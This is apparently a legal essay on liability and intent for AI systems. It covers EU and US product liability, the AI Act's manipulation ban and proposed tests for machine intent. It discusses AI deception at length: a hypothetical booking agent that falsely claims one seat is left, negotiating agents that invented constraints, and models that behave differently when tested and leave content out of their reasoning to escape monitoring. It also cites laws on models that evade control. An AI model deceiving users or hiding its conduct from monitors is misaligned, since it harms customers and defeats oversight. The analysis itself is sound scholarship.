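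A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within its control. Another defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance is not enough. A provider could hardly use this defence for the general tendency of language models to produce false statements, which is common knowledge, but might be able to use it for a rarer fault.

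The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be very difficult if only the company could examine the software, so the Directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. She must first show that her claim is plausible, and the company's trade secrets are protected. The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

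| What the case shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
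| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last presumption suits machine learning best, because an injured person can often show that something went wrong without being able to explain how. Suppose the company's records show that 2 in 10,000 users a month went to hospital with low blood sugar before the update, and 8 in 10,000 afterwards. If nothing else changed, the update accounts for (8 − 2)/8, or 75 per cent, of the later cases. The user can then argue that the update probably caused her low blood sugar, without anyone having to interpret the model's weights.

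The Directive is much less useful for harm that isn't physical. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. The customer who lost her fare to Oslo therefore gets nothing under the Directive, because she lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes. Starbuck would also get nothing under the Directive, because it excludes infringements of personality rights, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

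National parliaments also have to turn a directive into national law before one private party can rely on it against another. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament.

### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to fill the gaps. It would have applied to claims under national law, which usually require fault. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault and the other elements of the claim, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the damage, unless the defendant showed otherwise. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing harm.

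In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, giving the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI rules in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog, his criticism may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May, and the withdrawal took effect in October. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "a big reluctance" among national governments, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

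In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of Parliament demanded that the directive be brought back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to an exploding phone charger whose manufacturer has to pay. The Product Liability Directive already covers software that injures someone, which weakens the comparison. The gap is in cases like the Oslo booking. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is enough. But the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, told Tech Policy Press that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

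Even the withdrawn directive might not have helped the Oslo customer much. She would still have had to prove fault, and the disclosure rule would probably not have applied, since a booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption of causation applied only if a court found that causation was excessively difficult to prove. A simpler remedy would be a rule requiring the seller of a booking agent to refund purchases that no careful human agent would have made.

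### Defects and warnings in US law

American courts generally recognise three kinds of product defect: a manufacturing error, a dangerous design and an inadequate warning. They use two main tests for design defects, and some states combine them. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks at an acceptable cost.

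Suppose a check on extreme doses would cost the insulin app's maker $2 million a year and prevent 20 hospital stays, each of which costs the patient $300,000. The check would save patients $6 million, so the design without it is hard to defend. If the check also delayed correct doses and put 15 other people in hospital, the net saving would be $1.5 million, less than the check costs, and the company could reasonably leave it out. This test depends on what the designers could have foreseen, regardless of what they actually knew, and in practice it is close to negligence.

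In a failure-to-warn case, the claimant has to show that the maker left out a warning about a foreseeable risk and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. If she would have ignored the warning or already knew of the danger, the claim fails.

All of this assumes that the software is a product. The leading AI case on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people, celebrities and therapists. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, and that courts do not treat words and ideas as products.

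Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", a distinction she took from a Florida ruling on the ride-hailing app Lyft. Garcia could therefore pursue her claims that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Her failure-to-warn claim also survived, because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

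The distinction works for a missing age check but is harder to apply to a chatbot's imitation of human habits, because the chatbot's design determines its style and much of its content. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. On that reasoning, a good lawyer could trace almost any harmful answer to a design choice. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If a higher court decides that it is, claims about what a chatbot tells its users will become much harder to win.

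Garcia's claims against Google show that whether a plaintiff must prove knowledge depends on the claim. She argued that Google had supplied a defective component, a claim that doesn't require proof that Google knew of the defect. She also argued that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing, which requires proof of actual knowledge. Judge Conway let both claims proceed, the second because Google employees had allegedly researched and reported the dangers of the underlying model.

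*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such suits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but adds that early victories may equally give claimants false hope. The ruling assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places *Garcia* in a trend, which began with social media lawsuits, of courts looking at how software functions and rejecting the blanket argument that it cannot be a product. The 2026 ruling in Starbuck's case does not test that trend, because he sued for defamation. The families' pending suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, may test it.

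US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. The website PolicyRisk lists four grounds for a claim against a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise and a product that was dangerous when sold. A court could infer a defect in some incidents, and would normally assume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18.

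Under the bill, a deployer could be liable for misusing or altering a system without permission, but could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* adds that the bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law, which the firm thinks could be unfair. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so a state could probably keep a stricter rule. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

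The bill has made little progress. Two more senators signed on in March 2026, but the wtfvote.us tracker page *AI LEAD Act* lists no action since the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### "The objective, or the effect"

Effect-based wording can also define a prohibited practice. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation, and its mental element changed between the Commission's 2021 proposal and the final 2024 text.

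| | 2021 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive |
| Link to behaviour | "in order to materially distort" it | "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" it |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm |
| Likelihood | Caused or likely | Caused or reasonably likely |

Under the proposal, a regulator would have had to show what the technique was for. Suppose the travel agency's booking agent has learned from its sales record to tell hesitant customers that only one seat is left, when there are plenty. Nobody at the agency asked for this, so the wording "in order to" would have given the agency a good defence. Under the final text, the regulator can show the message's effect by comparing customers. If 12 per cent of those who saw the false message bought a ticket, against 7 per cent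 of similar customers who did not see it, the message changed the behaviour of about 5 in every 100 who saw it.

The Commission interprets the word "purposefully" objectively in the ban on manipulative techniques, although the word seems to require intent. Under its guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, the word covers techniques that are designed to undermine a person's free choice or objectively aim to do so. The ban can therefore apply to a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback, even if neither the provider nor the deployer intended it. A recital to the Act also makes clear that nobody needs to have intended the significant harm.

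The conditions are cumulative, so the regulator still has to show a prohibited technique, a material distortion of behaviour, a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The guidelines require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the distortion. They draw on EU consumer law, where an authority can rely on the likely effect on an average consumer without producing one who was misled. The false seat message would probably not meet the last condition, because buying a plane ticket too soon rarely causes significant harm, but it may still break consumer law.

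Intent becomes relevant again when authorities set the penalty, because Article 99 requires them to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Wrongs that depend on intent

Some wrongs are harder to define without a mental element. Fraud usually requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false, or does not care whether it is true, and who means the victim to rely on it. Without those elements, an honest mistake would also be fraud. Conspiracy requires an agreement. If two travel agencies' pricing programs each learn to match the other's increases because doing so is profitable, fares may rise as if the owners had formed a cartel, even though nobody agreed to anything. A ban on the effect alone would also cover a shopkeeper who sets prices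 by watching the shop across the street.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee explains why intent tests fail in such cases. Courts infer people's aims from conduct, but a developer who gives a learning system a broad goal, such as profit, may not be able to predict or explain how the system pursues it, so the system's conduct reveals little about what the developer wanted. For example, US law forbids traders to place orders that they intend to cancel, because such orders give others a false idea of demand. A trading program might learn to place and cancel orders in the same pattern, even though its owner intended only to make money and the program contains no readable plan to mislead anyone. If the law required proof of intent, the traders misled by those orders would lose their case.

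Bathaee proposes a sliding scale rather than strict liability, which he worries would punish developers for harm they could not foresee and discourage small companies in particular. If a program is transparent and a person supervises it closely, the ordinary intent test applies. The more freedom the owner gives to a system nobody can explain, the less the victim has to prove about intent. This gives companies a reason to supervise their systems, but a court would have to measure transparency before it knew which rule applied. Today's AI agents generate pages of text about their steps, which courts did not have in 2018, but that text may not reflect what produced the result.

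US discrimination law includes a rule based on effects, not just intent. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and requires intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. If hiring software invites 50 per cent of male applicants to an interview and 30 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 that federal guidelines treat as a warning sign. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let an applicant's disparate impact claim over screening software continue but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

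Disparate impact claims, which need no proof of intent, are easier to prove but more limited. Under the main federal statute on job discrimination, compensatory and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination. Constitutional claims of unequal treatment also require a discriminatory purpose. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases a low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private claimants.

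Punitive damages depend on intent almost by definition, because they are meant to punish. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company pays them only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. In the insulin case, the user could recover her losses without proving what anyone knew. To get punitive damages, she would need evidence such as an email in which a director decided to release the update despite bad test results.

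### Too strict, or too blunt

A rule that requires no proof of intent can deter useful products. Imagine a medical chatbot that prevents 50 serious injuries a year and causes 5. If its maker has to pay for all 5 and earns little from preventing the 50, it may withdraw the product, and there will be 45 more serious injuries a year. The Product Liability Directive is narrower because it holds a maker liable only if the product is defective. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and the public is not entitled to expect a medical chatbot that never errs. The Directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small software company that supplied a component. Even so, a cautious company may fear the Directive's presumptions of defect more than its definition of a defect.

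The opposite complaint is that these rules treat an accident and a scheme alike. If two companies sell insulin apps with the same fault, each owes an injured user the same compensation, even if one missed the fault despite careful tests and the other found it and stayed silent to protect its sales. This helps the user, whose hospital bill doesn't depend on what either company knew. But the company that stayed silent might treat the payments as a business expense, and the public would never learn what it did.

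The best reply is to let compensation depend on the defect or the effect, and to require proof of what particular people knew or wanted only for larger fines, punitive damages and prison. Article 5(1)(a) and Article 99 of the AI Act already make this distinction. Someone must still look for that proof, and claimants who can win without internal documents, such as a director's email, have less reason to request them. Regulators and prosecutors would therefore need their own powers to obtain such documents.

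A 2023 US Senate bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite, proposed a compromise for fraud as well. It would have removed the state-of-mind requirement for breaches of securities law involving AI, unless the defendant "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. A bank whose program misled investors would have to show how it had tested and supervised the program. The bill would thus punish carelessness as fraud, which seems fair when the penalty is a refund but much less fair when it is a prison sentence.

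Gervais and Nay would keep intent in such doctrines and adapt it to software. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional under a particular rule, without making the system a legal person. The court would still have to attribute the result to a human or a company, and it would have to be able to observe the factors.

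## Testing whether a system acted with intent

If a rule keeps its intent requirement, a court needs a way to apply it to software. Suppose a statute forbids false statements made "in order to" secure a sale, and the booking agent falsely tells hesitant customers that only one seat is left. The court would have to decide whether the software generated the message for that purpose, and then whether to treat the purpose as the travel agency's. Computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several ways to answer the first question.

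### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact definition of intent. Under this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intended their growth.

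For software, "good" means scoring highly on whatever the system maximises, which the paper calls utility. Suppose a sale adds 100 to the booking agent's utility. Misleading the customer gives a 90 per cent chance of a sale but subtracts 10, perhaps because some customers complain. Being honest gives a 50 per cent chance and subtracts nothing.

Misleading: 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80

Honesty: 0.5 × 100 = 50

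The agent therefore misleads. To find out why, an investigator guarantees one outcome at a time, so that it would happen even if the agent were honest, and checks whether honesty then becomes at least as good for the agent as misleading.

| What is certain under honesty | Value of honesty | At least 80? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | No | The agent misleads |
| The sale | 100 | Yes | It intended the sale |
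| The customer's false belief, at no cost | 90 | Yes | It intended the belief, as a means |
| A longer log file | 50 | No | The log file was a side effect |

In the third row, the customer already has the same false idea from another source, so the agent gets the 90 per cent chance of a sale without paying the 10. In the last row, the false message also lengthens the record of the conversation. A long record has no value to the agent, so supplying one changes nothing.

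The formal version of the definition holds the outcome fixed at what it would have been under the action the agent actually chose. Misleading closes only 90 per cent of sales, so honesty would be worth 90 in the second row rather than 100, but the agent's choice still changes.

Ward and colleagues require that the guaranteed set contain only outcomes needed to change the agent's choice. Otherwise, an investigator could guarantee the sale and the log file together, see the choice change, and conclude that the agent intended both. An agent can still have mixed motives under this definition. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, but would not give for any one of these benefits alone. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that the charity then sends her.

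The formal version also counts only outcomes that depended on the agent's choice. Suppose that out of every 100 customers, 50 would buy either way, 40 would buy only if misled and 10 would never buy. The agent intentionally causes only 40 sales. On a strict reading, it also intentionally deceives only those 40 customers, although it sends the same false message to all 100. That result is appropriate for a compensation claim, where the customer usually has to show that the lie made a difference, but not for attempted fraud, because the law also punishes lies that fail. A drafter could avoid the problem by applying the test to the agent's general practice of sending the message, rather than to each customer separately.

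### Purpose and foreseen effects

In legal terms, this test identifies purpose, the most culpable mental element in the Model Penal Code. Like the law, it also treats a necessary means as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an English case about a man who bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his larger aim. Similarly, the travel agency could not argue that its software aimed only to make a sale and that the customer's false belief was incidental.

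The guaranteed-outcome test does not show whether a system knew what its action would cause. In an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die but knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. If their deaths were certain anyway, he would still need the explosion to get his money, so the test classes the deaths as a side effect. But under the Model Penal Code he kills knowingly. English lawyers call this state of mind oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder.

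The earlier definitions on which Ward and colleagues built have the same gap. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes an addition to close it. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it believes the effect is almost certain to follow from either its action or the result it is aiming for. The second condition covers plans that are unlikely to succeed. If the bomb has only a 10 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, but the bomber still obliquely intends their deaths because they will almost certainly die if the plan succeeds.

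Suppose that when customers believe only one seat is left, they book in a hurry, skip the visa check, and are nearly always turned away at the border. The booking agent would obliquely intend those refusals only if its own predictions included them. As Ashton points out, some learning methods select actions without explicitly predicting their results. If the agent used such a method, a court would have no prediction to examine.

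Ashton also defines direct intent, which requires that the agent had an alternative, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit, or a court can infer it because an available alternative was less likely to produce the result. Ashton defends this inference by arguing that courts already make it when someone fires a gun at another person's head.

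Taken literally, the inference goes too far because it treats side effects as directly intended. The booking agent would directly intend the longer log file, since honesty was less likely to produce one. The bomber would directly intend the passengers' deaths, and few cases would be left for oblique intent to cover. A drafter would do better to use the guaranteed-outcome test for purpose and Ashton's "almost certain" test for knowledge.

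Either finding would be about the software and would have limited legal use. It would not make the system's owner an accessory, because accessory liability normally depends on someone else's crime, and software does not commit crimes. Ashton suggests using it as evidence of the owner's own state of mind, since a recognised test would make it harder for owners to deny knowing what their algorithm was aiming at.

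### Trying the test on real software

The figures in the worked example are invented, and nobody can look up how much a sale is worth to a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an investigator changes the environment so that an outcome is certain, then checks whether the system still behaves the same way. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always makes the best available choice, however its surroundings change, and misleads only when misleading is strictly better, a condition that no real product meets exactly.

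One example is a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went on to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, although anyone who had watched it play normally would have said it was after the coin. A version trained with coins in many places did change course when the coin moved. A court that looked only at a product's record of results could mistake its goal in the same way.

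Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended him to get help. In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting at the word once the user had said it, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. The "apple" case was a control, which showed that GPT-4 was not simply reacting to any mention of fruit.

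A third trial shows how the test can give a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence was supposed to fix only one thing, that the user would know how to make the explosive, but it changed something else too.

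An expert witness would face the same difficulty with the booking agent. A test customer who types "I'll buy whatever you tell me" makes the sale certain but also sounds less anxious, and the agent may react to the tone. The expert would need a control, such as an equally relaxed customer who has not decided to buy. The GPT-4 trials were demonstrations with a handful of prompts, too few to estimate how often the test would give a wrong result in court.

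### Three proposals from 2026

Gervais and Nay start with the law rather than the software. They see intent as a tool the law has always used to decide who should bear the consequences of an act. They separate three questions: status (is the system a legal person?), attribution (whose act and intent does its conduct count as?) and governance (which mix of liability, regulation and insurance should manage the risk?). They use "phantom agent" for a system that has no legal status but whose conduct has legal effects.

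A court would consider five factors before treating the system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule:

- how far the system chose its own means
- whether it kept to a goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky or vulnerable the setting is

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on the factors that concern behaviour. In 50 trials, they asked an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system and introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it nearly always tried a new method instead of repeating a failed command. They also ran 100 simulated negotiations between two agents over a software licence. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, although no prompt had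 suggested this.

The results are more useful as evidence about companies than about machines. Gervais and Nay argue that once such behaviour is well documented, a company that releases a negotiating agent without safeguards will struggle to deny that it knew of the risk, which bears on whether it was reckless. The same argument would apply to the travel agency and its false seat message.

The server experiment is weaker evidence of purpose than it appears. The agent changed its goal in none of the 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The researchers also supplied the goal in the prompt, so the agent's persistence shows that it kept following an instruction. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran both experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. A persistence test also may not reveal which goal a system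 is pursuing, because it blocks the means of reaching the goal instead of granting the outcome, as the guaranteed-outcome test does. The CoinRun program would have overcome many obstacles while moving right, and an observer could still have named the wrong goal.

The last two factors have nothing to do with purpose. If nobody can explain a system, or if its users are children, that may be a good reason to ease the burden of proof, but it is odd to conclude that the system acted more intentionally. Gervais and Nay would reply that legal intent has never described anyone's inner state, and they accept that one system might meet the threshold in a compensation claim but fail to meet it in a criminal trial. Because the factors have no weights, a company would find it hard to predict the result of either.

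Mukherjee and Chang trace human fault through the features of software, a method they call "operational agency". They use the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as one for foresight, and its safety design as one for care. A diagram, the "operational agency graph", maps how developers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced the result, so that a court can divide responsibility among them.

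In a lawsuit, lawyers could use this as a list of documents to request. The most important is the reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a reward function designed to get round copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. An instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence. If the booking agent's developer had rewarded completed bookings and never penalised false statements, the case would resemble the engagement example.

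The developers of the CoinRun program wanted it to collect the coin, but it learned something else. A reward function is therefore good evidence of what the developers wanted and weaker evidence of what the system learned to pursue. This is only a small problem for Mukherjee and Chang's method, because they are looking for human fault. If the system pursues something the developers didn't want, the claimant can still ask whether they should have noticed.

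Evidence of foresight would come from the software's own logs, confidence scores and warnings. Mukherjee and Chang compare these to the radios in a 1932 American case, in which a court faulted tugboat operators for lacking receivers that would have brought them weather warnings, regardless of industry custom. A developer who ignores a warning it already has is in a worse position than the tugboat operators.

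They go too far by adding the "embedded knowledge" in training data. A model trained on much of the internet has processed text about almost every known danger, so its developer would have constructive knowledge of almost all of them. They leave the limits of this idea to the courts.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators would give a system tasks that involve planning, tools and interruptions, and rate its behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (whether it starts actions on its own), temporal commitment (whether it sticks to a plan) and coherence. The average rating would place the system on one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). Systems at higher levels would need more human approvals and tighter limits on what they may do.

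Chiappetta and Mahari have not scored any real system. Their only example is a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant, which they score at about 3.0, the bottom of level 3. If an evaluator lowered one of its five ratings by one point, the average would fall to 2.8 and the assistant would drop to level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that systems might perform differently under evaluation than in use, and that nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would agree.

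The average also hides whether a system has foresight, which is what a lawyer most needs to know. A system rated 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight scores 3.0, the same as a system rated 3 on everything. Only the second can anticipate consequences, and both Ashton's definitions and the law's idea of knowledge depend on that ability. A score also would not show why the booking agent sent a particular message, because it rates the system's general capacities. It is better suited to a regulator deciding how much supervision a product needs.

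As their title indicates, though, memory, planning depth and access to tools are choices that developers make. In litigation, a developer who gave the booking agent all three can't easily present its persistence as an accident.

| Approach | What it asks about the false seat message | Main evidence | Subject of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Would it disappear if the sale were certain? | Repeated trials | The system's purpose |
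| Ashton | Did the system aim at the result, or estimate that it was almost certain? | The system's options and predictions | The system's purpose or foresight |
| Gervais and Nay | Do the five factors justify treating it as intentional under this rule? | Behaviour, design and setting | The system's conduct, attributed to a company |
| Mukherjee and Chang | What do the reward function, logs and safeguards reveal about their makers? | Documents from the companies | People and companies |
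| Chiappetta and Mahari | How capable is the system of sustained goal pursuit? | Scored tasks | The system in general |

### Reasoning text, test awareness and chance

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the booking agent's log contains the line "say one seat is left so that she books now", that line is better evidence of intent than an explanation a chatbot generates afterwards, such as the "admissions" on which Starbuck relied, because a plan written before the message could have influenced it. But much of the model's computation never appears as text, so the plan may have had little effect. A court will be tempted to read the line as a confession, and could then overestimate the plan's influence on the message.

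This evidence may be getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, is concerned with monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. In the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

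According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), newer models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps. They are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI found this in tests with explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use.

For a court, a written plan to mislead is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one proves little. An expert can check such a plan by making the sale certain and seeing whether the system still sends the message. If liability depended on incriminating text, developers would also have a reason to train their systems to write less of it.

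A test can give the wrong result because a model may respond to signs that it is being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's finding that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. If the booking agent's input shows that a customer is fictitious, the agent may stay honest throughout the test. The expert will then find no intent, even though the agent would have sent many false messages to a real customer.

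In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had written that software, so the difference between test and road emissions was strong evidence of human intent. A language model can learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone asking for it. That difference would still make the company's reassuring test results unreliable, but it would not show that anyone had planned to cheat.

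Records of real use avoid this difficulty. The travel agency's logs probably include both customers who said at the start that they would buy and customers who hesitated. If the false message went mainly to those who hesitated, that is evidence that its purpose was to make the sale. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as budget or destination, so the best evidence would combine logs with controlled trials.

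Chance is easier to deal with, because an expert can repeat the test. The formal definition assumes that a system's situation determines its choice, perhaps together with a hidden random number. In practice, the same prompt can produce the false message in one run and an honest answer in the next, so a single comparison is nearly worthless. Suppose an expert runs 100 conversations with a hesitant customer and 100 in which the sale is certain, and gets the false message in 62 of the first set and 8 of the second. The difference is 54 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. With only ten conversations of each kind and counts of 6 and 3, the margin would be about 42 points, which is larger than the 30-point difference.

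The larger trial also gives a rough estimate of the chance that a false message to any one customer depended on the sale being uncertain. If nothing else changed between the two sets of conversations, that chance is (62 − 8)/62, or 87 per cent. This would satisfy a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but it should trouble a criminal court, because about one in eight of the false messages would have appeared anyway. The calculation requires the model version and instructions in use on the day, so a legislature that adopts such a test should also require companies to keep them.

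### Does the test credit a machine with a mind?

Some computer scientists object to using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning that these words invite people to imagine a human mind. The usual reply is that courts already infer people's intent from conduct. Ashton quotes the trial judge in the English murder case *R v Moloney*, who told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look at his intent.

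The reply justifies using conduct as evidence, but it leaves out a difference between a jury's finding and a functional definition. Jurors who infer a man's intent from his conduct are drawing a conclusion about his state of mind, and they have good reason to believe that people have such states. Under a functional definition, a system that stops sending the false message when the sale is certain has met the definition, and there is no further state to infer.

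The definition is also easy to meet. Ward and colleagues concede that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat that stops heating when the sun has warmed the room counts as having "intended" the warmth, so passing the test is no evidence of a mind. A careful drafter might write that a system "pursued" a result, define that word by the test, and keep "intended" for people and companies.

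A finding that a system acted with intent means less than the same finding about a person, so it should have smaller consequences. It can reasonably help a customer undo a purchase, or help a regulator show what a sales technique was for. It cannot justify blaming the software, and Gervais and Nay likewise refuse to attribute a guilty mind to a machine.

They also respond to the concern that treating a system's conduct as intentional would in effect make the system a legal person. A finding of intent would apply to one legal rule at a time, give the system no rights, and leave responsibility with a person or company. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a US appeals court treated an algorithm's selection of videos as TikTok's own expression without the algorithm becoming a party to the case.

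Gervais and Nay compare AI systems with animals, which pursue goals and adapt to obstacles. The law has never needed to attribute intentions to animals. It holds their keepers responsible instead, especially when a keeper knows that an animal is dangerous. In *People v. Knoller*, the dogs' earlier behaviour mattered because it showed what their keeper knew. Tests of the booking agent could likewise help show what the travel agency knew. If people at the agency had seen the figures of 62 and 8 and left the agent running, a prosecutor would have ordinary evidence of their knowledge.

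## Describing deception and loss of control in frontier AI laws

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, refer to software that evades control, schemes or uses deception, though computer scientists have not agreed on a test of machine intent. These words normally describe someone with an aim. In these laws, they help determine when a company must assess a risk or report an incident, not whether anyone is guilty. A company that reads "deceptive" narrowly may therefore never report an event to a regulator.

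### What the texts cover

The State of California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

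- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, including the risk that a model they use internally circumvents their oversight.

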